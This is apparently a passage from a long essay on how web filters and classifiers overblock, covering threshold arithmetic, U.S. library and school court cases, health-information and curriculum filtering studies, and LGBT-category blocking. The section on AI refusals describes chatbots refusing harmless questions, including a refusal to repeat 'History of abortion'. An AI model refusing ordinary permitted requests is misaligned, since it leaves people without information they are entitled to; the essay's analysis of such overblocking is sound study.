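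Critics worry that broad terms blur important differences, such as that between a crime and an irritation. Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, replies that speakers can easily qualify what they say, by calling a remark "slightly" racist or specifying street harassment. Kitsik thinks the dispute is really over which problems should receive a community's attention, money and time.

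That defence works less well for filters, because a page either loads or doesn't. A customer who ticks "bullying" applies the same block to a death threat and an account of being left out at lunch. The benefits that Cikara describes also depend on people being able to name a harm and talk about it. If a filter vendor adopted a broader concept of harassment and applied it to everything on the subject, it could block the pages where people describe what happened to them. A charity may have good reason to include emotional abuse in "abuse" when it decides whom to help, but blocking text about emotional abuse needs a separate argument. If the vendor publishes the new definition, the widening is at least declared, and critics can argue about it.

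### Missed harms and wrongful blocks

A parent, journalist or official who finds something harmful that a filter let through may blame the operator. But when a filter blocks something harmless, often only the person blocked knows, and that person may ignore it, look elsewhere or assume the block was correct. The rules for US schools also favor blocking, because schools must certify that they filter certain images but not that they leave harmless pages alone.

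A short calculation shows how this affects the threshold. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, M the cost to the operator of missing a harmful item, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking costs the operator less on average when

(1 − p) × B < p × M, which means p > B ÷ (B + M)

Suppose that letting a harmful item through (M) is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one (B). The operator should then block any item with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. Now suppose that the operator hears about only one wrongful block in ten and ignores the rest. On average, it counts each wrongful block as only 0.1B, so its threshold falls to 0.1 ÷ 9.1, or about 1.1%. It will block items that are 98% likely to be harmless, even though nobody has changed their view of how bad either mistake is.

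A low threshold isn't always a sign of this distortion. If the harm is a biological weapon, M is enormous, and a careful operator who knew about every wrongful block would still accept many of them. Missed harms can also stay hidden, since someone who gets dangerous help from an AI model has no reason to report it. That would raise the threshold. The argument therefore depends on operators hearing about a larger share of their missed harms than of their wrongful blocks.

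The tendency of categories to widen more easily than they narrow is stronger in schools and libraries than in companies with competitors. A pupil can't choose another school filter, but a programmer whose harmless requests keep failing can switch to another AI product. The company then sees the lost revenue, even if the programmer never complains. People with no subscription to cancel have less of this influence.

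One-sided complaints could also affect the people who label items. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, feedback covered both false alarms and misses, and false alarms became the more common mistake as the target became rare. Such feedback would discourage flagging. By the same reasoning, a moderator who hears only about missed harms should flag more, though the experiments did not test this.

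### Getting a web filter to lift a block

If operators don't notice wrongful blocks, correcting them depends on the people affected. How easily library patrons could do this mattered in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the federal filtering law for libraries. Chief Justice Rehnquist and three other justices concluded that the ease of having a filter disabled dispelled concerns about overblocking. Justices Kennedy and Breyer agreed with the result for separate reasons. Kennedy wrote that there was "little to this case" if librarians would unblock a site or switch off the filter for an adult without significant delay, as the government said they would. He added that if some libraries could not do so, an adult could then challenge how the law worked in practice. Breyer considered the burden of asking comparatively small.

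The law allows libraries to disable filters but does not require them to. Under the E-Rate program, they may do so only while an adult is using the computer. A 15-year-old who is wrongly blocked from a site must instead ask the library or the vendor to unblock it, much as school pupils depend on case-by-case exceptions.

People may also be unwilling to ask. In the *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) Ruling*, the trial judges found that library patrons would be reluctant to request access to wrongly blocked sites on sensitive subjects, such as sexually transmitted diseases. The Supreme Court reversed their decision, and Rehnquist answered that the Constitution does not guarantee access to information at a public library without any risk of embarrassment. This resolved the legal question but left open how many patrons would go without a page rather than ask for it.

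A later case shows how a block can persist even where a library is willing to correct mistakes. The North Central Regional Library served five largely rural counties in Washington State through 28 branches. It refused to switch off its filter for adults, but it could unblock a site that the software had miscategorized. Anyone could ask the filter's vendor to review a classification through an online form. Yet the filter blocked the website of *Women and Guns*, published by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and nobody reported the block to the library.

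According to the Washington Supreme Court's *Bradburn v. N. Cent. Reg'l Library Dist* (2010), at least one of the foundation's members noticed the block and told the foundation, but the library received no report before the foundation and three library users sued. The library never argued that the site belonged in a blocked category, and the site was available by the time of the ruling. The case shows that a simple procedure can fail even when someone has noticed the mistake and nobody disputes it, though one case cannot show how often people report blocks. The site's subject wasn't especially embarrassing, and people might be more reluctant to ask about a more private one, since 20 of the branches had only one librarian.

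The court ruled for the library by six votes to three. American Libraries' *Ruling* (2010) noted that the decision concerned the state constitution and did not alter federal case law. The ACLU of Washington, which represented the plaintiffs, complained that the library also would not commit to unblocking individual sites promptly. Adults there could not count on the quick remedy that Kennedy had described.

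In the UK, the Open Rights Group, a digital rights group, built a website called Blocked to help people find and report wrongful blocks. Anyone can enter a web address, see which major internet providers' filters block it and send a request to unblock it. This is especially useful to site owners, who might otherwise hear about a block only from a visitor. Such a tool can record reports and reversals, and so measure how long reported mistakes take to fix. But it cannot count the blocks that nobody thinks to check, so the number of successful requests is only a lower bound on the number of mistakes.

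A category can also grow faster than individual removal requests can shrink it. In the worked model of the seeding loop, a single seed added about eight wrong items to a category within three generations. If users report one wrong item in ten, their reports will remove, on average, fewer than one of those eight. Removing an item also leaves in place any other wrong items that the program found by searching from it.

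### Getting an AI system to stop refusing

AI refusals are harder to discover and correct than blocks on a publication. *Women and Guns* had a publisher with a reason to complain and the means to sue. When a chatbot refuses a harmless question, no publisher could notice a lost reader, so usually only the person who asked can report the refusal.

An AI classifier also has no list of blocked items to inspect. It blocks whatever scores above its threshold, including questions that nobody has asked yet, so an outsider can find out what it blocks only by sending in questions and recording what happens. By contrast, the vendor of the Washington library's filter kept a database of more than 43 million sites, each with a category that someone could look up, dispute and change.

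A company can't unblock a wrongly refused question by deleting an entry from a list. It can add the question to its training data as a harmless example, but the retrained system may still block a reworded version or treat unrelated questions differently. Raising the blocking threshold would let the question through, along with everything else that scores the same, including harmful requests. Verified-access programmes let approved professionals past some blocks, but leave the category as wide as before for everyone else.

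Finally, a model may refuse a question on one attempt and answer it on the next. Suppose it refuses a harmless question 30% of the time. Many users who see the refusal will try again, get an answer and have little reason to complain. If one does complain, an employee who tests the question once has a 70% chance of seeing a normal answer and closing the report. Even five independent attempts have a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of producing no refusal. Other refusals happen every time, such as GPT-5's refusal to repeat "History of abortion". Telling the two kinds apart takes repeated runs, like those of Dai and colleagues.

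## How stricter filter settings block health information

Schools and libraries usually make a web filter stricter by selecting more of the vendor's blocking categories. In 2002, Caroline Richardson, Paul Resnick and colleagues at the University of Michigan measured how much health information each extra layer of categories blocks. According to the Associated Press article *Net Filters Can Block Health Sites*, the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health charity, paid $200,000 for the study, partly to learn how much of its own sexual health material students and library patrons couldn't reach. Schwartz (2002) pointed out in *Internet Filters Block Many Useful Sites, Study Finds* that most earlier studies had come from organisations with a strong view for or against filters. The Michigan study was the first major one in a peer-reviewed scientific journal.

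### The 2002 health study

The researchers first used unfiltered computers to search for 24 health topics, including breast cancer, herpes, abortion and birth control, and for some pornographic terms. They used six popular search engines, including Google, Yahoo and AltaVista, according to Women's eNews' *Internet Filters Screen Out Health Information* (2002). Raters then judged whether the results contained health information and whether they contained pornography. *See No Evil*, The Communication Initiative's summary of the study, puts the final test set at 3,053 health pages and 516 pornographic ones.

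The team tested these pages at three settings on six products: Cyber Patrol, 8e6, SmartFilter, Websense, N2H2 and a Symantec filter. The least restrictive setting blocked only pornography. The intermediate setting, based on one state's school network, added subjects such as nudity, drugs and hate. The most restrictive added any other category that a school or library might plausibly block, such as tobacco, swimsuits and dating.

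The filters blocked 87% of pornography at the least restrictive setting and 91% at the most restrictive. The share of health pages they blocked rose much more.

| Pages blocked, average of six products | Least restrictive | Intermediate | Most restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All health pages | 1.4% | 5% | 24% |
| Results for "safe sex" | 9% | 20% | 50% |
| Results for "condoms" | about 10% | 27% | 55% |

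Blocking rates varied widely by topic around the 1.4% average. At the loosest setting, a filter was about seven times as likely to block a page on condoms as an average health page. The filters blocked search results for "gay" about as often as those for "condoms", but hardly any pages on breast cancer. At the strictest setting, they blocked 6.9% of pages on breast cancer, 23% on sexually transmitted diseases, 32% on pregnancy and 35% on birth control, according to CBS News' *Internet Filters Can Work*.

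Some of the blocked pages came from the US government. At their strictest settings, some products blocked a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page about genital herpes and a Food and Drug Administration guide to birth control. Symantec's filter blocked a National Institutes of Health fact sheet on herpes even at its loosest setting. Extra blocking categories also caught pages written to prevent the harms those categories covered. Vicky Rideout, a vice president at the Kaiser Family Foundation, said that a category meant for sites that encourage drug use can also block sites that help people avoid drugs.

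The products often disagreed about which pages to block. At the loosest setting, 33% of safe-sex pages were blocked by at least one of the six products. Each product blocked only 9% on average, so the average blocked page was blocked by fewer than two products. If most of the blocked pages had been pornographic, the products would probably have agreed more often. At the strictest setting, 91% of safe-sex pages were blocked by at least one product, so almost every publisher of such a page would have lost some readers.

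### The marginal cost of strictness

The strictest filter setting blocks 24% of health pages, up from 1.4% at the loosest, and 91% of pornography, up from 87%. At these rates, someone who tries to visit 1,000 health pages and 100 pornographic ones would have 226 more health pages and 4 more pornographic pages blocked at the strictest setting than at the loosest.

| | Least restrictive | Most restrictive | Difference |
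|---|---|---|---|
| Health pages blocked | 14 | 240 | +226 |
| Pornographic pages blocked | 87 | 91 | +4 |

This person loses 226 more health pages so that the filter can stop four more pornographic ones, or about 57 for each.

The ratio depends on what the person looks at. With H health pages and P pornographic pages, it is

(0.226 × H) ÷ (0.04 × P) = 5.65 × H ÷ P

| Health pages | Pornographic pages | Extra health pages lost | Extra pornographic pages stopped | Ratio |
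|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 226 | 0.4 | 565 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 226 | 4 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 226 | 40 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 5,650 | 226 | 226 | 1 |

Moving to the strictest setting blocks more additional health pages than pornographic pages unless pornography makes up at least about 85% of the pages a person encounters. The share is lower for people searching for health information, since Richardson and Resnick found that they seldom came across pornography by accident. The loss also depends on the topic. For every 1,000 pages about condoms, moving to the strictest setting blocks about 450 more, twice the average for health pages.

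Moving from the loosest setting to the intermediate one blocks an additional 3.6 percentage points of health pages, and moving from there to the strictest blocks another 19. Each setting adds categories to the one below it, so the intermediate setting must have blocked between 87% and 91% of pornography. Even if the second move accounted for the entire 4-point increase in blocked pornography, it would still have blocked almost five more points of health pages for each additional point of pornography.

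For the person with 1,000 health pages and 100 pornographic ones, the strictest setting is justified only if a missed pornographic page (M in the previous section) is at least 57 times as bad as a wrongly blocked health page (B).

This calculation is somewhat unfair to strict settings because it counts only blocking pornography as a benefit. A school that selects the "gambling" category wants to block gambling sites, and the study did not measure how well the filters did that. Categories for swimsuits or tobacco are also unlikely to catch much extra pornography. But a school worried about gambling can select that category without also selecting dating and swimsuits. The figures are evidence against using the strictest setting as a precaution against pornography, which is the only listed category that federal law comes close to requiring schools to filter.

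### What filter supporters concluded

Both sides of the filtering debate welcomed the study. N2H2, which held about 40% of the school market, said in a press release that the study "scores a major victory" for filtering, according to Internet News' *Study*. Its spokesman, David Burt, called the research "very thoughtful and well designed" and said filters "block a little of what they're not supposed to block". Burt conceded that filters had once blocked important breast cancer information but said they no longer did. Donna Rice Hughes, president of the internet safety campaign group Enough is Enough, said the study "tells me the filters are working".

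At the loosest setting, the evidence largely supports filtering. A filter that blocks 87% of pornography and 1.4% of health pages is useful to many parents. Rideout said that "a little filtering is probably OK", and *See No Evil* (2002), a summary by the study's sponsor, KFF, says that filters can block pornography effectively without much harm to health searches unless they are at their most restrictive levels.

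Few schools seemed to use the loosest setting. The researchers phoned 20 school districts and library systems to ask about their filters. The school systems among them taught half a million students, and only one used the loosest setting. The survey was small, but the intermediate setting also came from a real school network, and it blocked more than a quarter of the pages on condoms. Moderate settings therefore work well for health information as a whole, but not for the sexual health topics that teenagers may be least willing to ask an adult about.

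Vendors could reply that customers chose these settings. N2H2 told the COPA Commission, which took evidence on protecting children online, that customers had asked for more categories because schools wanted to block chat and companies wanted to block sports sites. The company offered 34 categories by then. Resnick said schools and libraries should choose their settings through a "public and open process", PBS NewsHour reported. Judith Krug of the American Library Association went further, arguing that filters were fine for parents at home but not for institutions that might be a child's only source of the information.

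NTIA, an agency of the U.S. Commerce Department, sided mostly with the vendors in its August 2003 *Report to Congress*, which concluded that existing technology could meet most of schools' needs. NTIA had received a list of 26 laboratory tests of filters, 19 of which had found them effective. One vendor also told the agency that it had reviewed more than 60,000 requests to change its lists in under eight months, each within two days, and acted on a fifth of them. But teachers told NTIA that filters blocked pages they had chosen at home for lessons, and that they often didn't find out until the lesson had begun.

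In *Parents' Survey*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Tutor (2025) writes that filters still often miss obscene content and can block too much information on medical treatment, drugs and alcohol, and relationships.

### The choice of denominator

Richardson and colleagues reported false-positive rates for health pages. Many other studies report the share of *blocked* pages that were blocked by mistake, which was 82% in Haselton's study. That share changes with the traffic, even when the filter stays the same.

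Take the loosest setting again, which blocks 1.4% of health pages and 87% of pornography, and give it 1,000 health pages.

| Pornographic pages met | Wrong blocks | Correct blocks | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 8.7 | 62% |
| 100 | 14 | 87 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 14 | 870 | 1.6% |

This filter would look excellent if tested on traffic full of pornography and terrible on traffic with almost none, so a vendor or a critic could choose the traffic that suits their case. The false-positive rate is 1.4% either way, which makes it better for comparing two filters or two settings.

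The false-positive rate can also mislead because it depends on which harmless pages the tester includes. The strictest setting blocks 240 of 1,000 health pages, or 24%. If the tester adds 9,000 gardening pages and the filter blocks none of them, the rate drops to 2.4%, but the filter still blocks the same 240 health pages. Even a low rate can mean many wrongful blocks. In the library case, the government's expert conceded that filters in every US library would wrongly block millions of attempts to reach a page each year, according to court papers from the American Civil Liberties Union.

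That expert, Cory Finnell, had studied blocked sites at three public libraries. By the vendors' own definitions, 53 of 836 blocked sites were mistakes in Tacoma (6.3%), 27 of 185 in Westerville (14.6%) and 87 of about 1,600 in Greenville (5.4%). These percentages are shares of blocked sites, but NTIA's report to Congress presented them as a finding that every product excluded "between 6 percent and 15 percent of protected speech". For that to be true, a filter would have to block at least one in every 17 lawful pages. The judges may have encouraged the confusion by calling the share of blocked sites that were mistakes the "rate of overblocking".

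The judges in the *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) Ruling* were more careful about pornography that the filters missed. Finnell had sampled sites that the filters allowed and found that 1 of 159 in Westerville and 3 of 254 in Greenville should have been blocked, which gave underblocking rates of 0.6% and 1.2%. The judges objected that Finnell should have divided by all the sites that belonged in a blocked category. For the person with 1,000 health pages and 100 pornographic ones, the loosest setting allows 986 health pages and 13 pornographic ones. Only 1.3% of the allowed pages are pornographic, but the filter has missed 13% of the pornographic pages.

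Spam filter testers have the same trouble. Virus Bulletin's *Measuring and marketing spam filter accuracy* (2005) gives an example with 7,000 spam messages and about 3,000 legitimate ones. A filter that catches all the spam but also removes 73 legitimate messages is "99.27% accurate", yet it loses 2.43% of the legitimate mail. Those 73 messages are 1.0% of the mail it removed and 0.7% of all mail. Opus One's *Spam and statistics* notes that some people use "false-positive rate" to mean wrongly removed messages as a share of removed mail, while others mean their share of all mail.

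### Which pages to test

A clear denominator doesn't help much if the test pages are unlike the ones people visit. The judges in the library case gave little weight to two studies that used sites found through keyword searches. They preferred two that used library logs, because the logs recorded sites patrons had chosen themselves.

The logs may also have understated mistakes, because patrons knew that a filter was running and some may have avoided borderline sites. The two studies also disagreed about the same filter in the same library. David Biek, head librarian at Tacoma's main branch, judged about 2% of Cyber Patrol's blocks wrong by the vendor's definitions, while Finnell's figure was 6.3%. They used logs from different months, but their counting methods may also explain part of the gap. Biek sampled individual blocks, so a pornographic site that patrons tried 50 times had 50 chances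 to be selected and counted as a correct block, while Finnell counted each site once. Neither kept copies of the pages, so nobody could check their judgements later.

Richardson and colleagues built their test set from searches that imitated what a teenager with a health question might type. This suited their research question, but the test set cannot show how often such questions come up or how much pornography a typical user encounters.

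### The school curriculum study

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2003), a digital rights group, worked with the Online Policy Group to test whether web filters blocked pages that pupils might need for their lessons. The researchers searched Google for every topic in the official curriculums of California, Massachusetts and North Carolina and collected up to 50 results for each, or 973,215 in total, including repeats. They checked these against N2H2's filter, Bess, as one high school had set it up, and against SurfControl's filter with several sets of categories.

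| Filter and setting | Results blocked |
|---|---|
| Bess, as set up in one high school | 3.24% |
| SurfControl, ten core categories | 0.28% |
| SurfControl, core plus three more | 0.36% |
| SurfControl, every category | 69.79% |

The study's summary presents the last figure as the effect of the most restrictive settings, but it is a poor guide to what real schools block. About half of the blocks came from a category called "Education", which a school would more likely use to allow pages than to block them. The researchers thought that few schools would turn everything on.

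The researchers found that 97% to 99% of the blocked pages fell outside what the Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools to block. They examined 294 pages blocked by Bess and judged that 291 did not meet the legal standard. If that share holds for all 31,549 of Bess's blocks, the filter wrongly blocked about 31,200 of roughly 973,000 harmless results, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The share of blocks that were wrong is much higher, at 99%, because searches on school subjects turn up very little pornography.

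The overblocking rate also depends on using the law as the standard. By N2H2's own definitions, Bess miscategorized only 30% of a sample of 266 blocked pages. Its most common reasons for blocking were that a page was on a free hosting service (39%) or a commercial site (21%). Many of those labels were accurate but were poor reasons to keep a page from a pupil. For instance, Bess blocked a page about a school's community partners because the school used a free host.

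N2H2 had codes for education, history and medicine that customers could use to exempt pages from blocking. According to EFF, only 22 of the pages in the Bess results carried the education code, and none carried the history or medical code. The exemptions could have protected health information only if someone had applied the codes to the right pages.

Health was the most-blocked subject in all three states when SurfControl used its core categories plus three more. In California, the filter blocked 1.14% of results for health and 0.07% for science. One of the three extra categories was "Sex Education", so some of these blocks must have been deliberate. In North Carolina, the filter blocked 12% of results for a topic on how well condoms prevent disease and 8% for one on body changes during puberty. Each topic had at most 50 results, though, so 12% is no more than six pages.

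Not every blocked result would have helped a pupil. Bess blocked 42% of results for the topic of keeping hands clean, and the researchers suspected that many of these were pages about the Alanis Morissette song "Hands Clean". The study therefore measures how a filter affects searches on school subjects, but probably overstates how much useful material pupils lost.

### Random samples of the web

Philip Stark, a statistician, designed tests of filters for a trial over the Child Online Protection Act of 1998. The Act required commercial pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and the US Justice Department had to show that no less restrictive measure would protect children equally well. Filters were the obvious alternative, so the department, which had defended them in the library case, now had a reason to expose their faults. The ACLU had attacked filters in that case and now recommended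 them.

Stark's notes, *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*, describe pages drawn from random samples of the Google and MSN indexes, a week of real searches on AOL, MSN and Yahoo, and the most popular searches on Wordtracker. A consulting firm tried to view 68,150 pages and sorted the 63,105 that worked. Stark then tested 15 filter settings on the adult pages and on random samples of the clean ones. These are the results for the most restrictive filter.

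| Source of pages | Adult pages in the source | Adult pages blocked | Clean pages blocked | Clean pages blocked per adult page blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and MSN indexes | 1.1% | 91% | 23–24% | 22–23 |
| AOL, MSN and Yahoo searches | 1.7% | 94% | 13% | 7.6 |
| Most popular searches | 14.1% | over 98% | about 20% | 1.1 |

The first row happens to match the 91% and 24% from the strictest setting in the health study, although the two studies tested quite different pages. The last column falls by a factor of about 20 from top to bottom, mostly because popular searches return far more pornography. Because the samples were random, Stark could also estimate how much of a result might be due to chance. With 95% confidence, the most restrictive filter blocked at least 18% of clean pages in one index and at least 21% in the other.

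Some of the 15 settings also did better than others on both kinds of error. In the two indexes, the SafeEyes filter missed 15% to 16% of adult pages and blocked about 3% of clean ones, while Verizon's filter missed 40% to 42% and blocked 6% to 9%. Making a particular filter stricter does involve the inherent trade-off between overblocking and underblocking that the judges in the library case described, but a school with a poor filter could reduce both errors by buying a better one.

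The study's main weakness on health information is its definition of "clean". Stark drew the clean test pages from a group with no nudity and no reference to sex, which excluded any page about condoms. The overblocking rates therefore leave out the harmless pages that filters are most likely to block. Even so, the strictest filter blocked nearly a quarter of the clean pages in the indexes.

In March 2007, Judge Lowell Reed struck down the Act because the government had not shown that it was the least restrictive and most effective option (Mark, 2007, *Court Snuffs Internet Smut Law*). NCOSE, a group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, summarises the ruling in the headline of its page *ACLU v Gonzales* as "filters 95% effective and don't block health sites". The claim about health sites is nearly true of the loosest settings in the 2002 study, except for pages on subjects such as condoms,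 safe sex and homosexuality. At the strictest settings, the filters blocked one health page in four.

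## How broad labels came to block LGBT information

In the 2002 health study, filters set to block only pornography blocked about one in ten search results for "gay". Software can block a page about lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender (LGBT) people because a classifier misclassifies it as pornography, or because the vendor correctly files it under a category such as "homosexuality" or "alternative lifestyles" that a school then blocks.

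Classification errors can be crude. In September 2026, a school district in Richardson, Texas, said its filter had blocked a student's search for "Trump" after detecting the word "rum", according to WBAP's *SBOE Member* (2026). If the district is right, nobody had decided to block searches about the president, and the mistake was obvious once explained.

A school that blocks an "LGBT" category may lose far more LGBT sites than it would through labeling errors alone. Suppose a vendor sorts 100 LGBT sites, none of them pornographic, and labels 95 "LGBT" and 5 "pornography". A tester who checks each label against the vendor's definitions will find a 5% error rate, whichever categories a school blocks. A school that blocks only pornography loses those 5 sites, while a school that blocks both categories loses all 100. If the vendor corrects the 5 labels to "LGBT", the error rate drops to zero,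 but the second school still blocks all 100 sites.

An accuracy test misses these blocks because it takes the categories as given. Finding them requires comparing the blocked sites with the filter's purpose, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation did in its curriculum study.

### The "Don't Filter Me" campaign

In 2009, Andrew Emitt, a high school senior in Knoxville, Tennessee, used a school library computer to look for scholarships for LGBT students. The filter blocked the site of every LGBT organisation that came up in the search. Emitt then tried sites promoting therapy to change people's sexual orientation, which opened. The filter company said the settings were up to the school, and school officials weren't interested. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Emitt's district and another in Nashville, and students in dozens of Tennessee districts gained access to LGBT organisations'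 sites.

*“Don’t Filter Me” Interim Report* (Hampton, 2011) describes how the ACLU took the same approach nationwide in February 2011. The ACLU asked students to test whether their schools blocked supportive LGBT sites and allowed opposing ones, and to report the results online. Yale law students helped check the reports using screenshots or public records requests. By the end of August, the campaign had confirmed 84 reports in 24 states, and 96 schools with 144,670 students had changed their filters. The reports show that the problem was widespread, but they can't be used to estimate the share of schools affected because they came from people who had noticed a block and complained.

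The reports led to six products with a category for LGBT content.

| Vendor | Category | Position by September 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed Systems | "education.lifestyles" | Removed |
| Fortinet | "Homosexuality" | Vendor agreed to remove it |
| M86 Security | "lifestyles" | Renamed "lifestyle and culture", with a broader description |
| Websense | "Gay or Lesbian or Bisexual Interest" | Kept, with a notice that schools need not block it to block pornography |
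| Blue Coat | "LGBT" | Kept, with talks under way |
| URL Blacklist | "Sexuality" | Kept, and the subject of a lawsuit |

Most of the schools that the ACLU contacted said they had never meant to block LGBT sites. Many had turned the category on because they thought it covered sexually explicit material, and some did not know it was on. At least one vendor also seems to have been unaware of the effect on supportive sites. Patrick Bedwell, the vice president who handled marketing for the "Homosexuality" filter, said he first heard of it through the ACLU's campaign, according to eSchool News' *Companies respond to ACLU's 'Don't Filter Me' campaign* (2011).

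Blue Coat created its LGBT category in 2007 to make LGBT sites easier for students to reach. Separating these sites from explicit ones let schools block pornography without blocking them too. Although the new category made the company's sorting more accurate, it also let schools block all the LGBT sites with a single setting, and many did so when they saw "LGBT" on the menu.

Websense kept its LGBT category because private customers might want to block it. The ACLU answered that a vendor has no duty to supply the tool, and that the real solution was to stop putting LGBT sites in their own category. According to the ACLU, some companies did this by moving the sites into general categories such as "history" or "politics". A school can then block an LGBT history site only individually or along with the rest of the history category. Schools also no longer have a ready-made list for exempting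 all LGBT sites from other blocks, but that seems a small loss given how they had used the lists.

### The Camdenton case

URL Blacklist was a set of website lists that schools could add to filters they built themselves, which was cheaper than buying a commercial filter. Its creator worked in Britain under the pseudonym "Dr. Guardian". Camdenton R-III, a Missouri district with 4,100 students according to Education Week (2012), used four of the lists: "advertisements", "pornography", "mixed adult" and "sexuality". In August 2011, a student and four organisations whose sites the filter blocked, including Parents, Families, and Friends of Lesbians and Gays (PFLAG), sued the district with the ACLU's help.

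In *PFLAG v. Camdenton R-III School District* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, 2012), the judge found that URL Blacklist's "sexuality" list included so many LGBT sites because URL Blacklist had copied from DMOZ, a web directory compiled by volunteers. DMOZ had one section called "sexuality" and a separate one called "gay, lesbian, and bisexual", with subsections on history, law, politics and religion. More than 99% of the sites in each section appeared on the "sexuality" list. As in the quickest version of the seeding loop, apparently nobody had checked whether the label fit each site. DMOZ's volunteers had picked the best informational sites on each subject, so the list blocked some of the best information available.

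PFLAG identified 41 supportive sites on the list and tested them against five other filters designed for schools, none of which blocked any of the sites. URL Blacklist generally filed sites that condemned homosexuality under "religion", a category Camdenton did not block. But it filed Evangelicals Concerned, a religious site with a positive view of LGBT people, under "sexuality".

The filter was also bad at blocking pornography, its main purpose. In a test on 500 pornographic sites, it let through 150, while a rival product, CIPAFilter, let through 16, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Court orders Mo. district to stop blocking pro-LGBT websites* (2012). CIPAFilter's developer, who ran the test, also found that federal law requires schools to block only 2.4% of the sites on the "sexuality" list. That figure is rough, because the developer used CIPAFilter to classify the sites and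 had an interest in promoting it. But even if the true figure were several times higher, the list would not be a reasonable way to comply with the law.

Camdenton argued that it used the filter to comply with the Children's Internet Protection Act and did not discriminate by viewpoint. It listed some supportive LGBT sites that the filter left open. The judge thought the filter might have left them open only because URL Blacklist missed many sites in general, since it had missed 30% of the pornography.

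The district also relied on its procedure for unblocking sites. Students could ask by email or through a form on the block page, and staff would check the site and answer within 24 hours. Over five or six years the district received about 2,000 requests and granted around 80% of them. This is a much better service than many schools offer, but it also means staff overruled the filter about 1,600 times, although students presumably asked mostly about sites they expected to be harmless.

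The judge found that the procedure still burdened students looking for one side of a debate and not the other. The form asked for a username and gave "jdoe for John Doe" as an example, so students had reason to doubt that a request was anonymous. The student who sued as Jane Doe feared that asking would attract more taunting. Camdenton objected that Doe had not tried to open any particular blocked site. The judge replied that a student did not have to try to open a site already known to be blocked.

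Before the lawsuit, the ACLU wrote to the district twice to explain the problem. Camdenton unblocked the four sites the letters named but left the rest of the list unchanged. The judge saw evidence of intent in the district's continued use of the filter after these warnings and in a school board member's concern about "students accessing websites saying it's okay to be gay".

On February 15, 2012, the court ordered Camdenton to stop, within 30 days, using the filter as configured. The order was a preliminary injunction, so PFLAG had to show only a fair chance of winning, and the court's findings would not have been binding at a later trial.

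The ruling rested on the unequal treatment of two viewpoints, not on the number of harmless sites blocked. The judge wrote that a decision to exclude *all* resources on LGBT issues would face the more lenient standard from the Supreme Court's library case, under which a restriction need only be reasonable. A district that blocked both sides would therefore have had a stronger legal position, even though its overblocking would have cut students off from more information.

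### Netsweeper's "alternative lifestyles" category

Internet providers can use similar categories to filter a whole country's traffic. Netsweeper, a Canadian company, sold its filter to schools and national providers. Its block pages often included the blocked site's category, which let outsiders see why the site was blocked. For Citizen Lab's *Planet Netsweeper* (2018), researchers at the University of Toronto collected such pages between August 2017 and April 2018 and found 2,464 blocked addresses, counting an address once for each country that blocked it.

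Of these, 490 were labeled "pornography", some of them plainly in error. Google searches for "gay" and "lesbian" had this label in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. The World Health Organization's home page and its page on bird flu had it in the UAE and Kuwait, though not in every test. Gay Today, a news site, had it in Afghanistan. Gay.com had four different labels across three countries, including "match making" and "web proxy". The site once ran personal ads but had belonged to the Los Angeles LGBT Center since 2016, so some of the labels may have been correct years earlier.

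A further 28 addresses, all in the UAE, were labelled "alternative lifestyles". Netsweeper's definition covered habits "related to social relations, dress, expressions, or recreation" and "the full range of non-traditional sexual practices, interests and orientations". The blocked sites included the Human Rights Campaign, a gay men's health centre and an LGBT travel guide. Most of the sites fit the definition, so a check of Netsweeper's accuracy would have counted them as correctly labelled. At least one, the Catholic relief organisation Caritas, appears to have been mislabelled.

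Citizen Lab concluded that Netsweeper's "alternative lifestyles" category appeared to have no purpose except to help customers block non-pornographic LGBT content. Blue Coat's experience shows that a vendor can create such a category to help customers avoid blocking that content, but this is harder to believe of Netsweeper because its wording groups sexual practices with sexual orientation. A Missouri education network also used "alternative lifestyles" to block LGBT content in more than 100 school districts until the ACLU complained in 2011.

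Some of the blocks in these tests would rarely have affected anyone. A person who visits Google's home page before searching gets an encrypted connection, which hides the search terms from Netsweeper. The researchers' software encountered the block because it requested the unencrypted address directly.

Netsweeper removed the category after two rights groups, All Out and R3D, began campaigning against it. Its chief technology officer, Lou Erdelyi, said that it had been gone since December 25, 2018, according to Vice's *Canadian Internet Filtering Company Says It’s Stopped ‘Alternative Lifestyles’ Censorship*. When asked whether customers could still set up such a block themselves, Erdelyi said the company "cannot control how a person uses the tool". Without the category, a customer has to assemble its own list, which takes more work and is harder to do by accident. The removal would have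 made a large difference to a school that had selected the category by mistake, but probably much less to a government that wanted the sites blocked.

Citizen Lab's *No Access* (2021) later measured such blocking in six countries, using measurements from June 2016 to July 2020. The lab worked with OutRight Action International, an LGBT rights group, and the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), whose software runs on volunteers' devices. The software tries to open each address on a list and compares the result with one from an uncensored network. A mismatch could be an ordinary fault, so the researchers looked for known signs of deliberate blocking, such as the text of a provider's block page.

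Iran blocked the most LGBT addresses, 75, followed by the UAE with 51, according to OONI's *No Access*, a summary of the results. The researchers also calculated a blocking consistency for each address:

blocking consistency = times blocked ÷ times tested

In Saudi Arabia, this was above 75% for most of the LGBT addresses tested. Iranian providers appeared to block and unblock addresses over time, so a single test there could easily mislead. In Indonesia and Malaysia, providers blocked only international LGBT sites, and every local one on the list opened. Most of the blocked sites in the UAE no longer existed but were still on the blocklist, so the count of 51 overstates how many working sites were blocked there by the end of the study.

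The researchers chose countries already known to censor LGBT content and to display block pages, so the results cannot be used to estimate how common such blocking is worldwide. The published totals also combine the years before and after Netsweeper dropped its category, so they do not show whether the UAE's blocks eased after the change.

### Block records from US schools

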